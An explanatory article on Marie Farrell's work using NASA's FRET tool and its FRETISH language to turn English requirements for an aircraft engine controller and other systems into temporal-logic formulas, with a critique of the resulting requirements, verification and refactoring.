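# Marie Farrell's research on formalizing natural-language requirements with NASA's FRET

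## What does FRET do, and why did Farrell's team need it?

Marie Farrell is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what software should do and proving that it does so. Her PhD, from Maynooth University in Ireland in 2017, gave a mathematical meaning to a specification language called Event-B. She then worked on robots for hazardous environments before returning to Maynooth as a postdoctoral researcher on VALU3S, an EU-funded project on verifying automated systems, where she worked on requirements for an aircraft engine controller. She now holds a fellowship on autonomous space robots. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Fellowships 2022* page, the fellowship aims to develop new ways of "describing, analysing, and assuring" what such robots do when they act on their own.

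Much of this work uses FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center. A user types a requirement in FRETISH, a restricted form of English, and FRET turns it into a logical formula that other programs can check.

### The trouble with English requirements

Formal verification can show that a system has a property, but someone has to decide which property to verify. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) count that decision among the biggest bottlenecks in using formal methods. Luckcuck and Farrell made a similar point for a wider audience on the VALU3S website, where they wrote that formal verification takes time, skill and a clear specification, and that it doesn't solve every problem.

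Engineers mostly write their requirements in ordinary English, which is rarely clear enough. NASA's FRET team gives the example of an autopilot that must change state "when the system is supported and sensor data is good". This could apply at every moment the data is good, or only at the moment it becomes good. On the second reading, if the data was already good when the autopilot entered its current state, the autopilot doesn't have to leave that state. Both readings are reasonable English, but a proof about one is of little use to an engineer who meant the other.

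An expert could settle the matter by writing the requirement directly in logic, but that is slow and people make mistakes at it. Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues point this out in a 2026 conference paper on using language models for the translation, though the models often make mistakes too. Farrell's team had a further difficulty because the engine experts worked for an aerospace company and the logic experts worked at a university. In *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues tried FRET as common ground between the two groups, starting from 14 English requirements for the engine controller.

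### Temporal logic and the programs that check it

Temporal logic adds words for time to the ordinary logical words "not", "and", "or" and "implies". FRET mainly uses linear-time temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs of a system. A run is a sequence of states at time points 0, 1, 2 and so on. In the account in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a run satisfies a formula if the right things happen in it at the right times. Four operators do most of the work:

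- **always R**: R holds now and at every later time point.
- **eventually R**: R holds now or at some later time point.
- **next R**: R holds at the following time point.
- **R until S**: S holds now or at some later time point, and R holds at every time point before that.

For a lift, "always (callPressed implies eventually carArrives)" requires the car to turn up after every press of the button.

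A model checker takes a formula like this and a model of the system, which is a machine-readable description of how the system behaves, and searches all the model's states for a violation. If it finds one, it can report the run in which it occurs. But twenty on/off signals already allow more than a million combinations, and a realistic design also has numerical signals, so the search may never finish. This problem is called state explosion. A theorem prover avoids it by building or checking a mathematical proof that the property holds, though a person often has to help with some of the steps.

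FRET relies on other tools for verification and runtime monitoring. It can export requirements to the model checker Kind2 as contracts, which formally state what a component assumes and guarantees. It can also export them to Copilot, a framework for runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a running system and report violations. It cannot automatically export them to a theorem prover such as the one for Event-B, so anyone who wants a proof there must translate the requirements by hand.

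### The parts of a FRETISH sentence

Take an invented requirement for a pump that fills a water tank:

*in automatic mode when waterLow PumpController shall within 5 seconds satisfy pumpOn*

As the user types, FRET splits the sentence into fields and colours each one.

| Field | In the example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | in automatic mode | The stretches of the run where the requirement applies |
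| Condition (optional) | when waterLow | The event that triggers the duty |
| Component | PumpController | The part of the system that has the duty |
| Shall | shall | Nothing further; it is a compulsory keyword |
| Timing (optional) | within 5 seconds | When the response must hold, relative to the trigger |
| Response | satisfy pumpOn | What must be true |

The engine paper lists the condition as mandatory, but NASA's papers and Farrell's later ones treat it as optional, and several of her later requirements have no condition.

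A sentence with no scope applies to the whole run. Otherwise the user can choose before, after, in or not in a mode, or one of three "only" versions. "Only in automatic mode" is stricter than it looks, because the requirement must also fail to hold outside that mode. The ten timings are immediately, next, always, never, eventually, within a duration, for a duration, after a duration, until a stop condition and before a stop condition. Some of these are also stricter than in casual English. For example, "after 5 seconds" means the response must stay false for five seconds and then hold at the next time unit.

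### From sentence to formula

FRET chooses a formula based only on the kind of scope, condition and timing, ignoring names and numbers. This combination is the template key. For the pump, the key is [in, regular, within], where "regular" is the older papers' word for a condition that acts as a trigger. Eight scopes, a condition that is either present or absent, and ten timings give 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 keys. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same number.

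FRET's developers did not write 160 formulas by hand. Their program builds each one from the pieces that belong to its fields. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, set out the procedure, and a shorter pump requirement is enough to follow it:

*when waterLow PumpController shall satisfy pumpOn*

1. FRET finds no scope, a condition and no timing. A missing timing counts as "eventually", so the key is [null, regular, eventually].
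2. The timing supplies the innermost piece. Writing R for the response, this is "eventually R".
3. The condition, C, determines when that piece has to hold. A trigger is a time point where C becomes true after being false, or where C is already true at the start of the scope.
4. The scope would normally confine the result to certain intervals. Here it is the whole run, so nothing changes.
5. FRET puts waterLow in place of C and pumpOn in place of R.

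Before the last step, the formula is:

**always ((not C and next C) implies next eventually R), and (C implies eventually R)**

Suppose the water is low at time points 3, 4 and 5, and again at 9. Points 3 and 9 are triggers, but 4 and 5 are not, because the water was already low. LTL operators refer forward in time, so the first half of the formula detects the change at point 2, where C is false but will be true at the next point. The extra "next" moves the obligation to point 3. The second half covers a tank that is low at point 0, which has no earlier point where C could be false.

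In practice, FRET does this construction in advance. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, a 2020 paper by the tool's developers, Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes a cache that holds the formulas, diagrams and explanations for every key. When a user types a sentence, FRET looks up its key and fills in the names.

The exact meanings can surprise a user who reads FRETISH as plain English. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a pump that starts a year after the water runs low satisfies the short requirement. One start can also satisfy the requirement for several triggers. If the pump first runs at point 10, that counts as a response to the triggers at both 3 and 9, even if only the second shortage caused it to start. With a scope added, an "eventually" response must come before the mode ends. Adding a scope also weakens "within 5 seconds", because if automatic mode ends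 three seconds after the trigger, the pump need not have started at all.

"Always" has a different trap. "When waterLow PumpController shall always satisfy pumpOn" keeps the pump running from the first trigger to the end of the run, however full the tank gets, because the condition starts the duty and does nothing to end it. The user probably wants "until":

*when waterLow PumpController shall until tankFull satisfy pumpOn*

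The pump must now run at every time point from the trigger until tankFull holds. The requirement does not restrict the pump after that, so a pump that keeps running and causes a flood does not violate it. If the tank never fills, a pump that never stops satisfies the requirement, whereas LTL's "until" operator would count that run as a failure because tankFull never holds.

All of these requirements hold trivially in a run where the water never gets low. With no trigger there is no duty.

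In FRETISH, the condition in NASA's autopilot question therefore means "becomes true". For years, users who wanted the duty to apply at every time point where the condition holds had to work around this, for instance by putting an implication inside the response. Mavridou and colleagues have since added the word "whenever" for that meaning. That addition and a new field for probabilities have raised the number of keys to 560.

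### Can a user trust the formula?

For most purposes, FRET generates a second formula that looks backward from the present. It uses "historically", meaning at every time point so far, in place of "always". This suits runtime monitors, which have data only on what has already happened. The backward formulas are long at first, and FRET simplifies them where it can. In slides from NASA's FRET team, the general pattern for "in a mode, always satisfy R" simplifies to "historically (mode implies R)".

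An error in these patterns would spread to every requirement that used them, so the developers tested them heavily, comparing each formula's result on sample runs with the result required by the definition of FRETISH. The tests revealed mistakes. For example, one early formula for "within" could fail to detect that the system had missed the deadline set by one trigger if a second trigger occurred.

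Conrad and colleagues replaced testing with proof for the backward-looking formulas. They defined what each FRETISH field means in terms of intervals on a run, then used the theorem prover PVS to show that a run meets a requirement exactly when it satisfies FRET's formula for it. They also ran 10,000 test cases to check that their definition agreed with the one already in FRET. This is strong evidence that FRET translates these requirements into logic correctly, but an engineer can still choose the wrong FRETISH sentence, which the pump examples show is easy to do.

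For that, the user has to rely on the explanations that FRET displays beside the editor. One is a rewording of the requirement in fuller English. Another is the semantics diagram, a timeline with a shaded box for when the mode holds, marks for the trigger and the stop condition, and a coloured band for when the response must be true. A user who wrote "always" but meant "until" has a fair chance of noticing the mistake, because the band continues to the end of the diagram. FRET also has a simulator, in which the user changes the signals at individual time points and sees whether the requirement still holds.

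FRET also gives each requirement a field for rationale and comments, which can hold the original English and the reasons for later changes, so that a reader can trace a formula back to its source. Each requirement has an identifier, and the user can link a general "parent" requirement to more detailed "children". A child may have several parents. Farrell and colleagues stress that this link only organizes the requirements and has no logical force. A child inherits no definitions from its parent, and FRET does not check that the two are related. For example, if the parent mentions waterLow and the child spells this out as a level below 20 centimetres, only human readers know that the two are meant to be the same.

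### Why FRET and not another tool

Many companies already manage their requirements with IBM's DOORS, which stores them, links them and tracks changes. But DOORS does not require the sentences to have an exact meaning, and Farrell's team needed that. EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, is closer to FRET. It offers five sentence templates that cover most high-level requirements, and Lúcio, Rahman and colleagues report in *Just Formal Enough* (2017) that Rolls-Royce and many other organisations use it. But the templates are informal, so Lúcio and colleagues had to build a separate tool to analyse EARS requirements for controllers. FRET's developers borrowed from EARS when designing FRETISH, and attached a formula to every combination of fields.

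Farrell and colleagues say they chose FRET because it is free, open-source and under active development. They name DOORS, the open-source tool Doorstop and the commercial product Kapture as alternatives. They could also get help from FRET's developers. The engine paper was the first report on an industrial use of FRET by researchers outside its development team, but in it they thank Anastasia Mavridou, one of the developers, for her assistance.

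VALU3S's *Formal Requirements-Driven Verification* page warns that some requirements will not fit FRETISH, the tool's language, and that engineers still have to learn it, though this is far less work than learning a formal language. Giannakopoulou and colleagues likewise found that mission developers at NASA needed help at first but became effective "quite fast", because their requirements kept following the same patterns. FRETISH also cannot express some ordinary phrases, such as "for every sensor", which is awkward for a system that depends on several sensors.

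## How did 14 English requirements become 42 formal ones?

The engine in Farrell's study is a high-bypass turbofan, the kind most airliners use. Its software controller, known as a Full Authority Digital Engine Control, reads the engine's sensors and manages everything from fuel to the thrust reverser. The controller has to deliver the thrust the pilot asks for while keeping the shaft and compressors within safe speeds, even if a sensor fails, the engine's parameters drift or the outside air pressure changes abruptly. It must also detect surge and stall, in which the airflow through the compressor breaks down, and change mode to prevent them.

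Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021) name the industrial partner as United Technologies Research Center in Ireland in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*. Farrell and colleagues call it Collins Aerospace in their 2025 overview. The company supplied 14 English requirements, 20 test cases and a design model in Simulink, a program for drawing a system as connected blocks and simulating it. The test cases are abstract, with letters in place of numbers, and each gives a starting situation, an input and an expected result. The researchers and the company met for an hour a month over ten months, with extra meetings when needed. The company's scientists reviewed the FRETISH versions of their requirements and explained the intended meaning of the English.

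### The first pass: 14 parents

Twelve of the 14 requirements cover every combination of three factors: what goes wrong (sensor faults, mechanical fatigue or a rare hazard), whether the pilot is changing the thrust, and whether the controller must meet its control objectives or its operating limits (3 × 2 × 2 = 12). The other two are about changing mode.

The first requirement has the label UC5_R_1, because the engine was Use Case 5 in the VALU3S project. It begins: "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied". A bracket then gives settling time, overshoot and steady-state error as examples of the objectives. Farrell and colleagues turned this into one FRETISH sentence, with a true/false variable for each vague phrase:

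*if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)*

Here "&" means "and". The other 13 parents also have a condition and a response but no scope or timing. The new sentence turns the vague phrase into a variable, though it is no more precise than the English about what a sensor fault is. Nobody can verify the requirement until someone decides when that variable is true. The team used the parents as a list of terms to ask the company about.

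The parent requirements, read formally, are weaker than the English ones. They specify no timing, which counts as "eventually", so a parent about operating limits only requires the engine to be within its limits at some point after the trigger. An engine whose shaft spins too fast for a minute and then slows down would satisfy it. The 28 child requirements don't have this weakness because they all use "until".

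### The second pass: 28 children

Each parent about control objectives has three children, one per objective, and each parent about operating limits has one, which makes 24 children. The two mode-change parents have two children each, bringing the number of children to 28 and the whole set, including the 14 parents, to 42. The children mostly repeat a few definitions in different combinations, so the threefold growth does not measure newly discovered behaviour.

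| Phrase in the English | What it became in the children |
|---|---|
| Sensor faults | A sensor reads too high or too low by more than R, or gives no reading |
| Mechanical fatigue conditions | An engine parameter is too high or too low by more than R, or has no value |
| Low probability hazardous events | The outside air pressure changes by more than a threshold within a short time |
| Tracking pilot commands | The pilot's input sets the thrust to V2 while the observed thrust is V1 |
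| Control objectives | Settling time, overshoot and steady-state error are within their limits |
| Operating limit objectives | The shaft speed is between a lower and an upper bound |

Some of these formal requirements are narrower than the English. The test cases include only one of the rare hazards an engine might meet, an abrupt change in air pressure. The shaft's lower bound, however, appears in neither the English requirements nor the test cases, which mention only an upper limit.

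The definition of "sensor faults" came mainly from two test cases for UC5_R_1. In one, a sensor is off by up to R percent, and in the other it is out of order. The requirement applies to all four of the controller's sensors. The same test cases describe a pilot's input changing while the thrust is at V1, after which the thrust should settle at V2. The team learned in the meetings that this was what the company meant by "tracking pilot commands". The test cases also had separate symbols, A1 and A2, for the pilot's input, but V1 and V2 turned out to be enough.

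Other details came only from the meetings. The English requirements list settling time, overshoot and steady-state error as examples of control objectives, which suggests that there are others, but the company explained that only these three mattered here. Settling time is how long the thrust takes to reach its new value and stay there, overshoot is how far it goes past that value, and steady-state error is the gap that remains after it settles. Farrell and colleagues also learned that the requirement should start to apply when the gap between a reference value and the observed value exceeds one threshold, E, and stop when the gap falls below another, e. The English requirements mention neither threshold. The researchers admit that they at first misunderstood some of the company's text, so a translation without these meetings would probably have contained mistakes.

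The team's papers differ on what "tracking pilot commands" means. *Towards Refactoring FRETish Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) matches the phrase to the two thresholds rather than to the change in thrust. The change in thrust fits the published requirements better, because the child requirements for steady flight, when the pilot isn't changing anything, have the same thresholds.

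### One child in full

UC5_R_1.1 is the child of UC5_R_1 that deals with settling time. In the formula, "|" means "or" and "=>" means "implies". Its parts, in order, are:

1. *when (diff(r(i),y(i)) > E)*: the gap between the reference value r and the observed value y exceeds E.
2. *if ((sensorValue(S) > nominalValue + R) | (sensorValue(S) < nominalValue - R) | (sensorValue(S) = null)*: sensor S reads too high, reads too low or gives no reading.
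3. *& (pilotInput => setThrust = V2) & (observedThrust = V1))*: if there is pilot input, the set thrust is V2, and the observed thrust is still V1.
4. *Controller shall until (diff(r(i),y(i)) < e)*: the controller's duty lasts until the gap is below e.
5. *satisfy (settlingTime >= 0) & (settlingTime <= settlingTimeMax) & (observedThrust = V2)*: the settling time is within its limit and the observed thrust is V2.

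The other two children of UC5_R_1 have the same condition and the same "until", with overshoot or steady-state error in place of settling time. None of the published requirements gives a number for E, e, R or the maximum settling time. The English phrase "predefined, acceptable limits" has become a set of named limits, which still need values before anyone can check the engine against them.

### Does the formula match the test case?

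The company checked the child requirements for errors and omissions, and Farrell and colleagues report that both they and the company were confident that the requirements matched the intended meaning. But judging by its test cases and FRET's definitions, UC5_R_1.1 seems to differ from that meaning in the four ways described below. The team's papers discuss only one of these, the double use of observed thrust. The other three are inferences from the published text, and the company may have had reasons that the papers don't give.

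The first test case has a sensor that is off by *at most* R percent. The formula applies when the sensor is off by *more than* R, and R is no longer a percentage. Suppose R is 5 percent and the sensor is off by 2. This run fits the test case, but the sensor part of the formula is false, so the requirement never triggers and even a controller that responds badly satisfies it. The change may be deliberate, since the team elsewhere describes a sensor fault as a value too far from normal, and Farrell and colleagues mention that the definition changed during the meetings. If so, the controller must cope with no upper limit on the sensor's error, and none of the 20 test cases has a sensor that is off by more than R.

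The part about the pilot, "pilotInput => setThrust = V2", is also weaker than it looks. It is true when the pilot does nothing, because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. To require a pilot command, the formula would need "and" in place of "implies".

A missing pair of brackets may matter more. In most logical notations "and" binds before "or", just as multiplication comes before addition. If FRET follows that convention, the thrust conditions in part 3 attach only to the last sensor case, the one with no reading. A sensor that reads too high would then satisfy parts 2 and 3 by itself, whatever the pilot or the thrust was doing. The steady-flight child UC5_R_2.1 has the same layout but requires the thrust to be V1. One high reading could therefore trigger both requirements, and the engine would need two different thrusts at once. Brackets around the three sensor cases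 would prevent this. The conflict depends on FRET's order of precedence, which the engine papers don't state. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, a group of FRET developers and other NASA researchers, write only that FRET uses "the standard logical symbols" in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*.

Adding the brackets would not fix a more basic problem. The requirement triggers only when the observed thrust is V1. But "until", as Conrad and colleagues define it, requires the response from the trigger onward, and the response includes an observed thrust of V2, so the thrust would have to be V1 and V2 at the same time point. If V1 and V2 differ and e is no larger than E, every trigger violates the requirement, however good the controller is. The timing is also wrong, because the engine should reach V2 as the gap closes, but the formula requires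 V2 while the gap is still large and nothing once it is small.

Farrell and colleagues noticed that they had used the observed thrust in both places, expecting the response to have updated it. They warned that this wasn't obvious and could cause trouble in translation to other tools. They attributed the problem to FRETISH having no way to mark that a variable gets a new value. But the problem already exists inside FRET, because a FRETISH response is true or false at a given time point and cannot update anything. A timing such as "within" would be closer to the test case, because it gives the thrust time to change. The team didn't use explicit times because the English requirements had none, and they felt that implicit ones were closer to what they had agreed with the company.

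A corrected version may exist, but the team's later papers don't include one. The refactoring paper repeats UC5_R_1.1 unchanged, and the 2025 overview omits the requirement.

Two groups of specialists could easily miss this because FRET's semantics diagram looks the same whatever formulas the condition and the response contain, so it doesn't show a contradiction between them. A realizability check, which tests whether any implementation could satisfy the requirements for all possible inputs, is better suited to finding conflicts. When Pressburger and colleagues ran one on requirements for a NASA aircraft design, they found that their first version let the aircraft jump from flying on its wings to flying on its rotors without passing through the modes in between. The 2022 engine paper reports no such check.

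### Changing mode

Requirements 13 and 14 state that the controller shall "appropriately switch" between normal operation and surge or stall prevention. They took a lot of discussion because they differ so much from the others. Each has one child for switching into prevention mode and one for switching back, and these four children are the only requirements of the 42 with a scope. During normal operation, the controller must change mode if the surge-avoidance signal is on and the set speed of the engine's low-pressure spool differs from the sensor's reading by more than a limit. This applies whether the pilot or something else caused the difference, but the company wanted a separate requirement for each cause.

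A FRETISH user can write "in nominal mode" to say where a requirement applies, but Farrell and colleagues point out that the language has no built-in way to describe a change to another mode. In 2022 they wrote the response as *changeMode(surgeStallPrevention)*. The 2025 overview instead uses an ordinary variable for the new mode, as in *newMode = surgeStallPrevention*. They would like FRET to have a built-in variable for the current mode, so that the scope and the response could both refer to it.

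### How good is the evidence for FRET?

The company's scientists told Farrell and colleagues that the FRETISH requirements were "much more clear" than the English and that FRET was "very easy to use". They found it useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of a requirement. But they complained about small faults in the interface that came up very often. They also wanted to define their own sentence templates, for example with a timing inside the condition, and to export the requirements in a form that other programs could read.

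The researchers' main complaint was the lack of quantifiers, such as "for every". They wrote *sensorValue(S)* and intended S to mean every sensor, which they call a slight abuse of notation. The FRETISH sentence has no word for "every", so anyone who translates it for another tool has to know the convention. They also wanted users to be able to declare a variable's type once for the whole project, to make it clear which operations are valid for that variable.

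The worked example is good evidence that formalizing the requirements exposed gaps in the English, because the thresholds E and e are missing from the original text. The evidence that finding these gaps depended on FRET is much weaker. Another group might have found them by writing the requirements directly in temporal logic, or just by going through the test cases with the company for ten months. The study has no comparison group to rule this out. The researchers also didn't count the ambiguities or mistakes they found, or measure how long the work took.

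The praise comes from one partner, whose scientists had worked on the requirements and already knew other formal tools. This background made it quick to introduce them to FRET, and engineers without it might find the tool harder. The team made a training video for other members of VALU3S but reports no results from it. The researchers believe that FRET can scale to larger sets of requirements, but the engine study didn't test this, and they suggest that large sets may need reorganizing to stay manageable.

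The paper's claim to be the first industrial report from outside the FRET team may be correct, since Farrell's earlier FRET study, a 2021 paper on an inspection rover, wasn't an industrial project. But she co-wrote that study with Mavridou, so she came to the engine with experience of the tool and a working relationship with one of its developers.

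## How are the requirements traced to verification, and how far did that get?

Writing the 42 requirements was the first phase of a longer method, which Luckcuck and colleagues set out in their methodology paper. It has three phases:

1. The team turns the English requirements into FRETISH and questions the company until the details are clear.
2. The team verifies the design. In Phase 2A, FRET generates contracts in the language CoCoSpec, and a tool called CoCoSim checks them on the Simulink model with the help of Kind2. In Phase 2B, someone builds a separate model of the controller in another formal language and verifies that, using the FRETISH requirements as a guide.
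3. The team collects the results, models, proofs, counterexamples and versions of the requirements in a report. This can feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Phases 2A and 2B can run in parallel, and the team returns to Phase 1 if a problem arises in either. Phase 2B exists partly because Kind2 may run into state explosion. According to VALU3S's *VeRFoR* page, 2B is also more exhaustive because CoCoSim checks the contracts during simulations, although a simulation covers only the runs that someone chooses to try.

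The method is meant to provide traceability, meaning that an engineer should be able to trace a failed check back to the English requirement behind it, or look up the verification result for any requirement.

### UC5_R_1 from English to contract

Luckcuck and colleagues use the first requirement, about sensor faults during pilot commands, to illustrate the chain.

| Stage | Form of UC5_R_1 | Who or what does the work |
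|---|---|---|
| English | A sentence about sensor faults, pilot commands and control objectives | The company |
| FRETISH | A sentence with three true/false variables | The researchers, by hand |
| Temporal logic | A forward-looking and a backward-looking formula | FRET, automatically |
| Contract | A CoCoSpec guarantee, also named UC5_R_1 | FRET, automatically |
| Link to the design | The contract attached to the Simulink model | The researchers, with tool support |
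| Result | None reported | Kind2 |

The shared name links the guarantee that Kind2 checks to the requirement in FRET. If Kind2 reported a violation of the guarantee UC5_R_1, an engineer could look up that name in FRET and find the FRETISH sentence, along with anything the team had recorded about its origin.

UC5_R_1 has the same template key as the short pump requirement, so their forward-looking formulas differ only in names. The contract uses the backward-looking version, whose operators include H for "historically", SI for a form of "since", *pre* for a value at the previous time point and FTP for the first time point. With *pre* and FTP, the contract can detect a trigger by looking back one time point, whereas the pump formula had to look ahead with "next".

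Luckcuck and colleagues print this contract but don't explain how it treats "eventually", the default timing of all 14 parents. The response could still come later in any unfinished run, so the past alone can never show that "eventually" has failed. A backward-looking contract that has to hold at every time point therefore either never fails or is stricter than the FRETISH sentence. A successful check of UC5_R_1 would mean very little if the contract never fails, and more than the sentence requires if it is stricter. The child requirements avoid this problem because they use "until", whose violation is visible as soon as the response is false.

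The parent's contract also contains the variable *sensorfaults*, which is defined in the children. Someone has to write that definition using signals in the model before Kind2 can check anything useful. FRETISH can't express "for every sensor" but CoCoSpec can, so someone would have to add that to the generated contract by hand, as Farrell's team did in its earlier rover study.

### What did the team verify?

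Farrell and colleagues had started to generate contracts for Phase 2A when they wrote the engine paper in 2021. In their 2025 overview, they report that they had difficulty producing the contracts and attaching them to the company's Simulink model, apparently because the model was so large. They believe FRET's translation has since improved in response to their feedback. They give no Kind2 results for the engine.

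UC5_R_1.1 requires two thrusts, V1 and V2, at the same time point, a conflict that a smoother translation would not have fixed. *Paths to Heterogenous Verification* (Monahan, 2025), a talk by one of the engine paper's authors, shows a version with tidier variable names and the same conflict. Unless V1 and V2 are equal, Kind2 should find a violation in any model that can reach the trigger. That result would still be useful, because the team would then go back to Phase 1 to fix the requirement.

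For Phase 2B the team chose Event-B. An Event-B model has variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Each event can have guards, which must be true for it to happen. Rodin, the Event-B software, generates the statements to be proved and tries to prove them. The team planned to turn each block of the Simulink diagram into an event that can happen once its inputs are set. Pilot commands and limits such as the maximum shaft speed would come from outside the model. The team would then add the FRETISH requirements as further guards and invariants.

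An invariant has to be proved, so it can expose a fault in the design. If the team adds a requirement as a guard instead, the guard prevents the model from violating it, so the model will satisfy the requirement whether or not the Simulink design does.

Event-B doesn't directly support temporal logic, so whoever translates the requirements has to express "until" another way, such as with a flag that is set at the trigger and cleared at the stop condition. No tool checks that the translation means the same as the FRETISH sentence.

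The team built an Event-B model of the engine controller, but none of the following accounts names an engine requirement that the team proved or refuted. VALU3S says the model allows model checking and theorem proving but doesn't list any proved properties. Oisín Sheridan, whose PhD grew out of the engine work, wrote in the 2023 abstract *Refactoring in Requirements Engineering* that the team had "explored" both verification routes on the engine, but the abstract gives no results. The 2025 overview covers Event-B models only for the ventilator and the rover. Monahan's slides report 79 proof obligations that Rodin discharged automatically, but these were for the ventilator.

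### Are the children refinements of their parents?

Tracing an English requirement to a verification result also depends on the link between parent and child requirements, which has no logical meaning in FRET. In the engine paper, Farrell and colleagues proposed treating this link as refinement, a proved relation in which the detailed specification allows nothing that the abstract one forbids. If the three children of UC5_R_1 together refined it, proving that the controller meets all three would also prove that it meets the parent.

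Such a proof needs a statement that connects the parent's terms to the children's. For sensor faults, they suggested this one, which they call an abstraction invariant:

**sensorfaults ⟺ (sensorValue(S) > nominalValue + R) | (sensorValue(S) < nominalValue - R) | (sensorValue(S) = null)**

The symbol "⟺" means the two sides are always both true or both false. Replacing an abstract variable with equivalent detail in this way is called data refinement. The "when" and "until" clauses match nothing in the parent, so Farrell and colleagues treated them as superposition refinement, which adds new detail to an existing specification. They did the same with the change in thrust, because an equivalence between true/false statements can't easily express giving a variable a new value.

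Farrell and her co-authors wrote that the link "appears to us to be formal refinement", at least for the engine requirements. They left the proof to future work, planning to translate the requirements into a language that supports refinement and see whether a theorem prover could complete the proofs. In the 2025 overview, the link is still informal, and they again suggest formalizing it in a future version of FRET.

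Judging by FRET's definitions, the proof might well fail for UC5_R_1. Adding a guard to an Event-B event restricts the system by limiting when the event can happen, but adding a condition to a FRETISH trigger loosens the requirement, because the duty arises in fewer situations. The children of UC5_R_1 apply only when the gap between the reference and observed values exceeds E. If a sensor fails while the controller is following a pilot command and the gap stays below E, the parent requires the control objectives to hold at some later point, but the children require nothing. They may therefore allow a run that the parent forbids. The right values for the limits might rule this out, but the published requirements don't give any.

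The team found a clearer counterexample in the lung ventilator requirements, which came with parents and children already marked. Under the parent requirement, FUN5, pressing a button begins start-up once the ventilator is connected to the breathing circuit, air supply and power. Its child, FUN5_3, requires that no patient be connected during start-up and self-test. The child adds a separate safety rule rather than detail about the parent, and it introduces the self-test, which FUN5 doesn't mention. Farrell and colleagues judged the two to be at the same level of abstraction and put them in the same Event-B machine, without a refinement step between them. Some of the ventilator's other parent-child pairs did work as refinements, for example where the child added a timing parameter to an event. A tool that treated every parent-child link as refinement would therefore be wrong about some of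 them.

### Eight copies of one definition

The company's English requirements repeat seven phrases, such as "sensor faults" and "control objectives", which the team calls fragments. In their refactoring paper, Farrell and colleagues count each fragment in four to seven of the 14 parent requirements. This repetition does little harm in the parents, where a fragment is only a variable name, but the child requirements contain the full definitions, and the definition of sensor faults appears in 8 of the 28.

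That definition changed during the meetings with the company, and each change meant editing eight requirements by hand. If someone missed one, the same English phrase would have two formal meanings, and FRET would accept both. A later proof about the outdated child requirement would still trace back to "under sensor faults" but would concern a different kind of fault.

Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, borrowed a remedy from programming. Refactoring code means reorganizing it without changing what it does, for example by moving a repeated calculation into one function. Their version for requirements, Extract Requirement, has four steps:

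1. Create a new requirement with a descriptive name, such as SENSOR_FAULTS.
2. Copy the repeated definition into it as the condition. The response is a true/false variable that represents the definition.
3. Replace the definition in the original requirements with the new name.
4. Check that the original and new requirements together have the same meaning as before, or at least imply it.

Sensor faults were easy to extract because the text was the same everywhere. The control objectives were spread over three child requirements, so the researchers gathered them into one new requirement. This made the three children of UC5_R_1 identical, and the researchers deleted two of them. Combining the objectives is safe because requiring all three limits at every time point until the gap closes is the same as requiring each limit separately.

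"Tracking pilot commands" was harder to extract because its definition was split between the condition and the response. The researchers extracted only the part in the condition. If they had also moved the response, *observedThrust = V2*, a pilot command could have triggered that response without any sensor fault. UC5_R_1.1 is now much shorter. Its condition is *when ACTIVE if (SENSOR_FAULTS & TRACKING_PILOT_COMMANDS)*, its timing is *until NOT_ACTIVE*, and its response is CONTROL_OBJECTIVES together with *observedThrust = V2*.

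The researchers found two further fragments, ACTIVE and NOT_ACTIVE, in the "when" and "until" clauses of the child requirements. With the original seven, these make nine new requirements.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 14 | 14 |
| Children | 28 | 16 |
| Extracted fragments | 0 | 9 |
| All requirements | 42 | 39 |
| Definitions of fragments | 132 | 9 |

The total of 132 comes from the paper, but the rows behind it add up to 131. The last row matters more than the small drop in the number of requirements, because changing the meaning of "sensor faults" now takes one edit.

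The nine definitions may be too few. The four child requirements about changing mode compare spool speeds against their own limits, and two of them reverse the comparisons. One shared definition of ACTIVE would change what these four require, and Luckcuck and colleagues don't explain how it covers them.

### How much did the equivalence check prove?

The researchers used Spot, a library for comparing temporal logic formulas, to check the 14 parents and 16 remaining children against their originals. In 24 of the 30 cases, the old and new formulas were equivalent. In the other six, which are the merged children, the new formula implied the old one. For example, UC5_R_1.1 used to cover only settling time and now covers all three control objectives.

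Before running Spot, Luckcuck and colleagues replaced the detailed terms in the requirements with true/false variables, because Spot couldn't handle the originals. The check is therefore good evidence that the refactoring preserved the triggers and timing, but weaker evidence that it preserved the definitions. This could matter for the missing brackets in UC5_R_1.1. Moving the three sensor cases into their own requirement has the same effect as putting brackets around them, so if "and" binds before "or" in FRET, the refactoring changed the requirement, probably for the better. Spot would not detect this change if a single variable stood for the whole sensor-fault definition, and Luckcuck and colleagues don't specify how much each variable replaced. No equivalence check would find the clash between V1 and V2, because it is present both before and after the refactoring.

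The new requirements also don't fully define their variables. SENSOR_FAULTS has no timing, so it only requires the variable to become true at some point after a sensor goes wrong. The variable need not become true at once, or stay false while the sensors are working. Luckcuck and colleagues justify the link between the variable and its definition intuitively and suggest recording it in FRET's rationale field. A formal link would need something closer to the "⟺" in the refinement proposal. In a 2025 paper with the same title as the earlier abstract, Sheridan lists the best template for extracted requirements as an open question.

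### MU-FRET

In the 2022 study, the researchers refactored the requirements and prepared the formulas for Spot, both by hand. The team at Maynooth has since built its own version of FRET, MU-FRET, to automate this work. According to VALU3S's *MU-FRET* page, a user can extract part of a requirement for reuse, and the tool uses the model checker NuSMV to check that the behaviour stays the same. MU-FRET performs the extraction only if the check succeeds.

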